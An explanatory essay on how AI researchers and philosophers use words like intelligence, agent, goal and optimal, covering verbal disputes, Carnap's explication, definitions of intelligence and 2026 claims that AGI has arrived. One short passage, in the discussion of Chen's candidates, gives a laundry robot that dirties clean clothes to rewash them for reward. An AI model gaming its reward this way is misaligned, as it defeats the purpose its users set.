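# What AI researchers and philosophers mean by intelligence, agent, goal, value, optimal and friendly

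## Why do ordinary words cause trouble in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take thought when people do them. Its researchers took "intelligence" from psychology and ordinary speech, "agent" from philosophy and economics, "optimal" from mathematics, "value" from ethics and economics, and "friendly" from everyday talk about people. Each of these central words gained a technical meaning in AI and kept its old ones. The distinct meanings of a word are called its *senses*, and a fair number of quarrels about AI arise because two people use the same word in different senses without noticing.

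Two people, Ana and Ben, might watch a chess engine (a program that plays chess) beat a grandmaster and agree about how it works. It looks ahead through the moves each side could make, gives each resulting position a number that estimates how good it is for the engine's side, and plays the move that leads to the best number it can force. They also agree that it will give up its queen if checkmate follows, that it will find another way to win if the opponent blocks the first, and that it does nothing between games. But Ana says the engine wants to win, and Ben says it wants nothing and only computes numbers. When Ana points to the queen sacrifice, Ben replies that it shows how good the numbers are, and they can argue like this for an hour without telling each other anything new about the engine.

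In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018), Dan Bruiger argues that much of AI's non-technical vocabulary is unclear, and he lists sixteen such terms. Seven name mental life or ability (mind, consciousness, thinking, perception, belief, knowledge, intelligence), four concern what a system is after or how well it serves (goal, value, optimality, friendliness), and the other five are agent, machine, embodiment, simulation and containment. He thinks AI researchers borrowed many of these words from conscious human life and applied them to computation without asking how much of the old meaning still held. A "knowledge base", for instance, is a store of sentences that people wrote, and the computer does not supply their meanings. He regards talk of a program's beliefs or goals as shorthand that attributes to the program meanings from the programmer's mind. The shorthand worries him partly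 because a program might one day have purposes of its own, and people who had always talked that way could miss the change.

Bruiger posted the essay himself, and it carries no special authority. Borrowing everyday words is also not a fault in itself, since physicists borrowed "work" and "force" successfully by defining each exactly. Still, the list is a useful guide to which words may cause trouble in AI. These words are unclear in different ways, and a remedy for one kind of unclarity can be useless for another.

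### Polysemy, vagueness and contested concepts

A word with several related senses, such as "agent", is *polysemous*. Irina Spiegel's *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two senses of "agent". Computer scientists apply the word to anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, with goals set from outside. Philosophers typically reserve it for a being that has its own intentions and goals and has deliberated about them. The chess engine is an agent in the first sense but, according to most philosophers, not in the second. Both claims can be true because they use the word differently. Polysemy does no harm while people keep the senses apart, but someone who begins an argument with one sense and ends it with another commits *equivocation*, and the conclusion does not follow.

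Vagueness is a matter of borderline cases, and a word can be vague even when it has only one sense. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without direct human intervention. A coffee machine does so a little and a learning program rather more, as Spiegel notes, and she finds no absolute boundary between autonomy and mere automatism. Nobody can name the software update at which a car with driver assistance became an autonomous car. Splitting the word into senses would not help here. A regulator who needs an answer can draw a line, say at so many kilometres without a human hand on the wheel, and defend it as useful. ("Autonomous" happens to be polysemous as well: philosophers connect it with *nomos*, law, and keep it for beings that prescribe their own rules of action.)

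In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a problem that is harder to resolve. He imagined a championship in a game something like skittles, with no points and no judges. Each team bowls in its own style, relying on speed, direction, swerve or spin, and its supporters call it "the champions" and try to win over the other teams' supporters. The supporters could agree about every throw and still disagree about which team are the champions. Telling them that one team is the fastest and another the straightest would not end the dispute, because each group claims that its team plays the same game best.

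Gallie set out conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. The word must credit someone or something with an achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank their importance differently without absurdity. New circumstances must be able to change what counts as the achievement in ways that no one can specify in advance. People who use the word must also know that others contest their use, and must defend it against those rival uses. One of his examples was democracy, where some people put first the power to vote a government out, others equal access to office, and others the constant participation of citizens.

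He saw that a merely confused use of a word could also meet these five conditions, because the supporters might be wrong to think they are all watching the same game. So he added two more. All sides must trace their use of the word back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be at least plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves on the original achievement.

Gallie's examples came from art, politics and religion, but among the words of AI "intelligence" fits his conditions rather well. Calling a machine intelligent is usually a form of praise. The ability has many parts, and people weigh them differently. AI researchers have tended to put problem-solving first, while Bruiger thinks intelligence is basically the capacity of a living body to survive and reproduce. New machines keep doing things that nobody had in mind when writing the older definitions. Nearly everyone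 takes the human mind as the exemplar. It is doubtful whether "intelligence" meets the last condition, since it is hard to show that the dispute has improved either machines or the study of them. If "intelligence" is contested in this way, listing its senses will not end the dispute, because each side wants the word for its own sense. The list is still worth making, because Gallie thought it always fair to press the parties on whether they are really talking about the same achievement.

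### A test for verbal disputes

Ana and Ben may be in any of these difficulties, or they may have a real disagreement that neither has managed to state. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to find out in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A *verbal dispute* is a disagreement that arises only because the parties use a word in different senses. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. James resolves the dispute by separating two senses of "go round". The man goes round the squirrel if the phrase means being to its north, east, south and west in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

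James could give a definition for each side, but few people can do that for a word like "wants", so Chalmers recommends a method that needs no definitions. The parties ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms. They then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of their original disagreement. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they find none, the dispute was verbal, with one exception discussed below.

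On Chalmers's working definition, the new disagreement is "part of" the old one if agreeing that the new sentence is true would lead the parties to agree that the old one is true, and agreeing that the new one is false would lead them to agree that the old one is false. He excludes sentences that do this only through agreement about how to use words. For example, two people might resolve whether Pluto is a planet by agreeing that astronomers should use their terms however best serves science, but they would have settled what "planet" is to mean without learning anything about Pluto.

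Suppose Ana says that a chess engine wants to win and Ben says that it doesn't. To test whether they disagree only about the word, they can restate their views without "wants", "desires", "tries" or "aims". They agree that the engine finds another route to checkmate when its opponent blocks one, and that it will do nothing to stop somebody who reaches for the plug. They also agree that its programmers chose its objective and, let us suppose, that it feels nothing when it loses. If they can't find a sentence they disagree about, the dispute was verbal. Ana was using "wants" to mean steady steering towards a result, and Ben was using it to mean a felt urge. Chalmers suggests subscripts for such cases, so both can write that the engine wants₁ to win but does not want₂ to.

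Suppose instead that Ana thinks the engine does feel something when it loses. She and Ben would still disagree under the ban, but this may not be part of their original disagreement. Ben would grant that the engine wants to win if he came to believe in the feeling. It is less clear whether Ana would take back what she said if she came to doubt the feeling. If she would, they were arguing about machine feelings all along and can drop "wants" for good. If she would still say it because of the queen sacrifice, they have two disputes, a real one about feelings and a verbal one about "wants".

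Ben might still protest that wanting₂ is what wanting *really* is. Chalmers replies that once the parties agree on all the properties of both kinds of wanting, it is hard to see why this would matter, except as a fact about how English speakers use a word. He accepts that it does matter in some cases. A court may have to decide whether an act counts as "murder", whatever philosophers say about the word's senses, and words such as "torture" keep their force even after their senses have been distinguished. Some speakers also leave a word ambiguous because the ambiguity suits them.

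The exception to the test is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people banned from using it could still disagree about morality but couldn't state their disagreement. "Feels" may be close to this. If Ana and Ben went on to ban "feels", "experience" and "conscious", they might fall silent while still disagreeing. Chalmers expects such cases to be rare in English and to involve only very basic concepts. People can also fall silent because they haven't thought hard enough, and a later paper, *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, warns that anyone who calls a careful philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof. The verdict also holds only for the pair who took the test, so two other people who argue about the engine may have a real disagreement.

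*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book about AI, applies the same method of elimination, naming it after a party game in which a player must get a partner to say "baseball" without using "bat" or "pitch". It retells a story from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, about a panel with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier was arguing that no machine could be intelligent because it was just a machine. Yudkowsky lost patience and asked whether a program would be intelligent if it rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew off to Alpha Centauri. If Lanier would accept that a machine could do all this but still not call it intelligent, they disagree only about the word; otherwise they disagree about what machines can do. The chapter gives only Yudkowsky's account, which doesn't settle which disagreement it was. It then replaces "intelligence"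 with "efficient cross-domain optimization", and a reader who is unsure what "optimization" means can apply the method again by replacing that word too.

### Carnap's criteria for a better concept

Banning a word can settle an argument, but nobody can write an AI textbook without "agent" or "goal", so researchers eventually have to define such words more precisely. The 20th-century philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap called this *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one fit for a stated purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the old concept the *explicandum* and the new one the *explicatum*.

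The work has two stages, as Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, sets them out. First comes an informal clearing-up, in which the author picks out which use of the word is at issue, with examples of what clearly falls under it and what does not. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact account of "true" as it applies to sentences, and left "true friend" alone. Then the author states rules for the new concept. Because the old concept was inexact, no single replacement is the correct one. Carnap judged candidates by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

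- Similarity to the old concept. People must be able to use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters. Carnap allowed large differences. Biologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish with a narrower one (roughly, a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water), and whales dropped out.
- Exactness. The rules for applying the new concept must be sharper than the old ones, as a temperature in degrees is sharper than "warm".
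- Fruitfulness. The new concept should appear in many laws or generalisations. Temperature does, and "warm" does not.
- Simplicity. Between candidates that do well on the other three, the simpler one wins.

Carnap's work on "confirms" shows why the clearing-up stage is needed even in a technical field. When scientists say that evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, they may mean that *H* is probable given *E*, so that P(*H* | *E*) is above some threshold, or that *E* makes *H* more probable than it was, so that P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*). With the threshold at 0.9, a result that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.20 confirms it only in the second sense, and a result that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 confirms it only in the first. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a few seemingly obvious principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other.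 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains that some of those principles concern one sense and some the other, and that mixing them produces the absurd result.

Suppose Ana says that a system wants a result if it brings that result about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. Judged by the criteria, this definition is simple, and it is fairly exact because somebody could count the starting points and obstacles. It is also fruitful, because it lets a spectator predict that the engine will beat a weak player from a position nobody has seen before, without predicting a single move. It does less well on similarity. A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees from many starting temperatures, even with a window open, so by this definition it wants the room at 20 degrees. Ana may accept that, as biologists accepted that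 a whale is not a fish. Ben will say she has changed the subject, which is the philosopher Peter Strawson's objection to explication in general.

### The reinforcement-learning loop and three example systems

Several of the disputed words have a technical sense that comes from *reinforcement learning*, a way of training AI systems by giving them numerical rewards for what they do. At each step, the system receives an *observation*, which is some information about its surroundings, and produces an *action*. The surroundings change, and the system receives a new observation along with a number called the *reward*. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy, often over millions of rounds, to increase the total reward.

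A chess program that learns in this way observes the board, and its actions are the legal moves. Its reward might be 0 after every move until the last, and then 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. At the start it plays almost at random. After each game, the training procedure makes the winning side's moves a little more likely in similar positions and the losing side's moves a little less likely. Some blunders get credit because they occurred in games the program won anyway, but the luck averages out over a very large number of games. The procedure doesn't require the program to enjoy its reward. The policy need not even receive the reward as an input, so the developers can stop computing rewards after training and the program will play exactly as before.

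The disputed words give usefully different results when applied to three systems: the chess engine, the thermostat and a *language-model agent*. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a task. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and developers usually train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions. The agent in this example has a web browser and a payment card, and a traveller has typed "book me a trip to Lisbon in the second week of May, not too expensive".

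| System | What it observes | What it can do | Where its policy comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature of a room | Switch the heating on or off | An engineer wrote it, in one line; there is no reward and no learning |
| Chess engine | The position on the board | Make a legal move | Programmers wrote it, or reinforcement learning produced it, or some of each |
| Language-model agent | The traveller's request, web pages, error messages | Write text, some of which other software carries out as searches, clicks and payments | Training on text, then further training that includes rewards; no one wrote it out as rules |

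A thermostat's objective is a number on a dial, and a chess engine's is in the rules of the game. An agent that books flights gets its objective as an English sentence, which the traveller may not have thought through. Suppose it books the cheapest flight, which has a nine-hour overnight stop. The traveller might complain that the agent pursued the wrong goal, does not share human values, optimised the wrong thing, or just is not very intelligent. An engineer would make a different repair for each complaint.

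## What does it mean to call a machine intelligent?

A traveller who calls an AI booking agent "not very intelligent" after a night in an airport might mean that it did the job badly, that any sensible adult would have known better, or that it learned nothing from his complaint and will book the same stopover next year. A program can have one of these faults without the others. For example, it might do a job well without learning anything, or learn quickly but be useless at first.

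Researchers have built definitions of intelligence on each of these ideas. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list seventy-one: eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. Most of them fall into five groups, according to what somebody would have to measure in order to apply them:

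- Success at goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's version is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments".
- Learning. The psychologist H. Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity".
- A profile of human abilities. Fifty-two experts signed a statement that lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thinking, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly.
- Adaptation under shortage. The AI researcher Pei Wang requires a system to adapt although it has too little knowledge and too little time.
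- Survival. K. Warwick's definition is "the mental ability to sustain successful life".

Legg and Hutter think the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They find that many definitions describe an individual that deals with an environment, succeeds there relative to some goal, and adapts when the goal or the surroundings change. Their own definition combines these features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They argue that it doesn't need to mention learning and understanding separately, because an agent without them would fail in most environments. Their summary fits the AI researchers' definitions better than the psychologists'. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the AI researchers' eighteen definitions but in only two of the psychologists' thirty-five, which more often concern judgement, abstraction and learning.

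### Clever behaviour and the factor *g*

A chess engine's wins are observable behaviour. To say that it wins *because* it is intelligent is to claim also that something inside it accounts for the wins. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, complains that many definitions leave it unclear whether they concern the behaviour or the inner capacity. People see clever behaviour, infer a capacity for it, and then cite that capacity as the cause, which he compares to Molière's joke about a sleeping potion said to work because of its "dormitive principle".

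Psychologists have a serious candidate for the inner capacity. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as reasoning, language or spatial puzzles, tend to do well on others. A statistician can use a large table of such scores to calculate the one number per person that accounts for the most shared variation. Spearman called the factor common to the tests *g*, for general intelligence, and some psychologists take *g* to be what "intelligence" means.

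The evidence for *g* goes beyond the correlations that *g* should explain. Bruiger quotes, in a footnote, a review by Burkhardt and colleagues, who report that *g* has a genetic basis, goes with brain size and cortical thickness, and predicts school results, job performance and health. Bruiger also repeats a charge from the psychologist Henry Schlinger that *g* is a *reification*, a correlation that people have mistaken for a thing, and that those correlations are the only evidence for it. That charge is too strong.

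But *g* could predict all these things even if it were a summary of many abilities, like an average, rather than a measure of one thing in the head. Suppose the mind has a hundred small skills and each test draws on thirty of them. Almost any two tests will then share some skills, so their scores will correlate. A person's overall score will predict her exam results, because exams draw on the same skills, and genes that improve many of the skills will look like genes for *g*.

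Whichever account is right about people, it may not hold for machines. Spearman's correlations hold across a human population. A psychologist can use a pattern puzzle to draw conclusions about a child's schoolwork because children who do well at one tend to do well at the other, but a program may solve pattern puzzles and do nothing else. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that researchers have already built systems specifically for IQ questions, and that a large model's training data may have included the questions.

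An IQ score measures how far a person is from the average of some human group, which is set at 100. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reject such a scale for machines, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology would keep moving the average. The psychologist E. G. Boring said that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This is an *operational definition*, one that defines a word by the test used to decide whether it applies. It works tolerably for schoolchildren, but it can't be used to decide whether a thermostat is intelligent, because a thermostat can't take the test.

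### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter built an absolute scale of intelligence from the reinforcement-learning loop. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent earns a reward if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the agent's best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess, so even a measure of success depends partly on learning.

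An agent's success in an environment is V, the total reward it can expect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose a steady agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while an explorer experiments for eighty rounds, earning 0.2 on average, before it finds a way to earn 1. After a hundred rounds the steady agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. After a thousand, the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Researchers commonly discount later rewards at some chosen rate, but Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to depend on that choice. They instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. V then always lies between 0 and 1, and each environment sets its own balance between early and late rewards.

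The results from different environments must then be combined, and because there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits all four just as well and gives 58 for the fifth. They think a good test should, on average, reward agents for choosing the simpler rule.

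They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(μ). This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a fixed general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. The measure is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, V(π, μ) is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and Σ is the sum over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, and each extra bit in its shortest program halves it.

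Which of two agents counts as more intelligent can depend on the weights. Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game with a one-bit program and a maze with a two-bit program. Their weights are then 1/2 and 1/4. On another reference machine, the maze might have the shorter program and so the larger weight.

| Agent | Reward in the coin game | Reward in the maze | Score if the coin game weighs 1/2 and the maze 1/4 | Score if the coin game weighs 1/4 and the maze 1/2 |
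|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.55 |

B now scores higher than A in the last column, although neither agent behaves any differently. Changing the machine can change K by no more than the length of a program that lets one machine run the other's programs, so mathematicians often treat the choice as harmless. But K is an exponent here, so a difference of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved that with a suitably chosen machine, any computable agent scores close to the top of the scale.

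Simple environments dominate the sum even on an ordinary machine. If the shortest program for chess, opponent included, is 5,000 bits long, then perfect chess adds at most 2^(−5000) to an engine's score. The engine could gain more from slightly better guesses in a trivial coin game. Legg and Hutter would accept a low score for the engine, since they want to measure breadth. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. But breadth across very simple puzzles may not be the breadth anyone had in mind. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score, and any practical test has to approximate the measure.

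### Performance or learning?

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult is currently better at almost everything, but the child learns new things quickly. Legg and Hutter lean towards judging intelligence by learning. An agent may solve a hard problem immediately just because it has experience, they say, or eventually just by trying a vast number of solutions, so intelligence seems to be a matter of adapting as fast as the problem allows. Their formula is broader, because it counts reward regardless of how the agent obtained it.

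The psychologist Raymond Cattell had already divided *g* this way, into *crystallised* intelligence (the knowledge and abilities a person has acquired) and *fluid* intelligence (the ability to deal flexibly with new problems). *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023), a survey of group intelligence in machines, describes the same split among AI researchers. Some see intelligence as a collection of skills at particular tasks, and others see it as a general ability to learn.

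In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The definition uses three terms. *Priors* are what the system has before it starts on a task, whether evolution or a programmer put it there. *Experience* is the information it takes in while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond what the training covered. In simplified form, for one task and one required level of skill, the score is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. The full formula also weights the tasks and averages over both tasks and courses of training.

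Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game equally well. The generalisation difficulty is 0.8, and both programs start with priors of 0.1 (the units are invented). A program that needed experience of 0.3 scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2, while one that needed experience of 1.5 scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 1.5) = 0.5. A developer could raise either program's skill by writing good strategy into its code or by letting it play another million games, but this would also raise the denominator. Chollet wanted to stop developers from getting a high score in this way, and he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to apply the idea.

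Chen thinks Chollet's definition departs too far from ordinary usage. Children learn some things better than adults do, so the definition implies that a person's intelligence falls with age. This objection has some force, since adults bring more prior knowledge to most tasks and Chollet's formula divides by it. Chen argues less convincingly that the definition would rank machines far above people because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. The formula penalises the amount of experience used, not the time taken, so a program that needs a hundred thousand examples where a person needs five scores poorly, however fast it reads them. Chen also takes the definition to assume unlimited data, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that lowers the score for using more data.

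He makes a better point about learning curves. One student may reach 90 per cent mastery quickly and then stop improving, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first near the end. Which of them learns more efficiently depends on the level of skill the examiner chooses to require.

### Adaptation and survival

Wang's definition excludes far more systems than Chollet's. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang contrasts traditional programs, which are designed to do something in a predetermined, correct way, with minds, which do their best in varied situations with whatever they have. He therefore defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, a shortage that involves three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to manage its memory and processing power. It works in real time, so a new task may arrive at any moment and a late answer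 may be worthless. It is also open, so it has to accept a task even if the content is new or new information conflicts with its beliefs.

Wang says a system adapts if it uses its past experience to prepare for the future, even if the future turns out differently and the preparation makes things worse. Legg and Hutter make a similar point with a story. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and after twelve rounds any intelligent player will keep saying yes. The player does not know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in round thirteen. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live, which Legg and Hutter call dumb luck.

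Wang says the opposite of intelligence is a constant ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. He considers conventional computer systems to have no intelligence, however useful they are. A fixed procedure is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, so he does not mean this as an insult. Intelligence is useful only where the environment changes slowly enough for past experience to help.

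This puts Wang at odds with Legg and Hutter over whether a definition of intelligence should include resource limits. AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of their scale, has unlimited computing power, and they call adding such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people do not usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. He seems right about how people use the word, since they would not think a pupil intelligent for finishing a one-hour exam in a year. But someone who only wants to know how strong a chess engine is can reasonably ignore how much searching it does.

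Wang also objects that an agent's actions cannot change the environment in their framework, but this is an overstatement. The underlying rule stays the same, but the probabilities in μ depend on everything the agent has done so far, so a wrong turn in a maze changes what the agent meets next.

According to Chen, a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis offered experts nine definitions of intelligence. Wang's had the most support, but only 56 per cent agreed or strongly agreed with it.

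Bruiger, who equates intelligence with the ability to survive, would restrict the word further, to living things. He argues that things matter to an organism because it keeps itself in existence by its own activity and depends on its surroundings to do so. A tool has no such stake, and any intelligence it shows belongs to the people who designed it or use it. People often suggest that machines might think without brains, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping. Bruiger replies that birds and aeroplanes share more than aerodynamics, because both fly to fulfil a creature's wish to get from one place to another.

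The comparison does not help Bruiger much. An aeroplane has no wish to go anywhere, but people still say that it flies, and they don't attribute the flying to its engineers. The chess engine is a harder case for him, because if its intelligence really belongs to its programmers, it is odd that it can beat them. Bruiger can answer that the programmers have automated a skill and made it more effective, as people do with any tool, but then whether the engine plays skilfully is a separate question from whose skill it is.

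Survival is also a poor measure for comparing the intelligence of living things. Bruiger accepts that every living thing is intelligent by this standard and admits that this sounds trivial. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Bruiger's account of *general* intelligence is more informative. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so in stable conditions natural selection favours automatic routines that need less of it, and any pressure towards general intelligence would come from unstable conditions. This fits Wang's view of when intelligence is useful, and it does not depend on reserving the word "intelligence" for organisms.

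### Chen's comparison and his own proposal

Chen wants a single definition of intelligence that would allow a fair comparison of people and machines. He judges six candidates by Carnap's four criteria: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

IQ scores are exact and have been fruitful in the study of people, but they leave out much of what "intelligence" covers. "Solving complex problems" is easy to grasp but inexact, because a problem that is complex for one solver is simple for another. Without the word "complex", the definition would include a slime mould that finds its way through a maze. Maximising reward is a simple definition, but it conflicts with ordinary usage, because a laundry robot rewarded for cleaning might maximise its reward by dirtying clean clothes and washing them again. Adaptation, under which he groups both Wang's definition and Legg and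 Hutter's, is too broad because it includes tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing. Defining intelligence as learning efficiency departs too far from the existing concept.

The sixth candidate, accurate prediction, works best, but it too has odd consequences. Under this definition, a weather-forecasting system would be intelligent, and a man who foresees rain but leaves his umbrella at home would be just as intelligent as one who foresees rain and takes his.

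So Chen adds a condition, proposing that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. He divides prediction into a *spontaneous* kind, in which a subject, unprompted by anything outside it, simulates what would happen, and a *reactive* kind, such as seeing a truck and jumping aside. He calls the ability to benefit *gainability*, which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be.

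This proposal has trouble meeting Chen's own criteria. It does well on similarity. In the fable of the crow and the pitcher, the crow drops in pebbles because it foresees that the water will rise, and then it drinks. People call this sort of behavior intelligent. Chen concedes a small loss on simplicity, but exactness is a bigger problem. By his own rule, a definition loses exactness if a key word changes its meaning between people and machines, as "memory" does, and "benefit" changes its meaning at least as much. In his section on exactness, he argues mainly that the proposal matches human prediction well, which is a point about similarity. He also gives no rule for weighing prediction against benefit. If one subject predicts better and another benefits more, their ranking depends on the weights, as it did for agents A and B.

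This problem also affects testing. Chen suggests using simulated worlds that both people and machines could enter. A laundry robot would say when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, and the examiner would measure how wet the clothes were at the end. But dry clothes benefit their owner, and Chen's definition concerns the benefit to the subject or to what the subject values. Unless someone can show that the robot values dry clothes, the test measures how useful its predictions are to other people.

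He concludes that the AI agents now in business use lack spontaneous prediction or gainability, so they do not count as intelligent and their level cannot yet be measured. This is disappointing, because the definition was meant to compare them with people. The conclusion is also open to question. A language-model agent may draft several itineraries, compare the waiting times and discard all but one before it books anything. This looks a good deal like simulating consequences, even if a traveller's request prompted it.

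### What a clearer claim would specify

Someone who calls a machine intelligent could start by saying which tasks they have in mind. Wang notes that if people choose tasks only humans can do, each task drops off the list as soon as a program does it, and AI becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet". Memory and arithmetic were once considered hallmarks of intelligence, but were dropped once machines could do them. A list fixed in advance avoids this problem, though its author has to defend the choice of tasks and the weight given to each.

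Calling a machine intelligent also requires a standard. Human performance is a natural one, but doing something as well as a person differs from doing it the way a person does, much as flying differs from flying like a bird. Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine's conversation could pass for a human's. Wang notes that Turing offered passing this test as a sufficient sign of thinking, but not a necessary one. An intelligent alien, for example, would probably fail the test.

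Anyone who calls a machine intelligent should also say whether they mean what it can do now or how well it learns. The difference affects whether machines could become more intelligent than people. Wang argues that if intelligence is a set of solvable problems, machines will almost certainly become more intelligent than people, because their set keeps growing while the human set stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles for doing one's best with limited means, a machine that follows them may solve more problems than people do, but there is no higher kind of intelligence for it to reach.

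The definitions classify the thermostat, the chess engine and the booking agent as follows. The chess engine here no longer learns, because its programmers have finished work on it.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward across all environments (Legg and Hutter) | Close to the bottom, but above zero, since some environments reward any behaviour | Hardly higher, because chess is one complicated environment | Probably much higher, because it can attempt many kinds of task |
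| Efficiency at acquiring skills (Chollet) | None | None now; low during training if it needed millions of games | Disputable: it picks up some tasks from a few examples, after training on a vast amount of text |
| Score on human intelligence tests (Boring) | No verdict | No verdict | A score, which may reflect test questions in its training data |
| Adaptation with too little knowledge and time (Wang) | None | None | Some within a task, when it works around an error; little between tasks if it keeps nothing |
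| Survival (Bruiger) | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own |
| Prediction and benefit (Chen) | None | It predicts replies, but a win does it no good | Not intelligent, according to Chen |

The traveller can now make a complaint that someone could check. He might say that the agent makes bookings a human travel agent would have queried, which a developer could test on a few hundred past requests. Or he might say that it repeats a mistake after he has corrected it, which he can test himself by asking for another trip.

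## Has artificial general intelligence arrived?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad, roughly human-level ability. A chess engine doesn't qualify because it can only play chess. Researchers have never agreed on how broad the ability must be or how to measure it, so people can read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions about whether AGI has arrived, as many did in September 2026.

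On 3 September, OpenAI released a language model called GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to another reporter's account cited in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials.

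Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society complained in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Their earlier remarks suggest what they meant. Earlier in 2026 Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there", in an interview quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer but would still be "jagged", meaning brilliant at some hard things and poor at some easy ones.

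Huang used a much odder standard, which was whether an AI could start and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in March when that would be possible, Huang said it already was, adding that Fridman had not said the company must last. Huang also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to Jacobs (2026) in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*.

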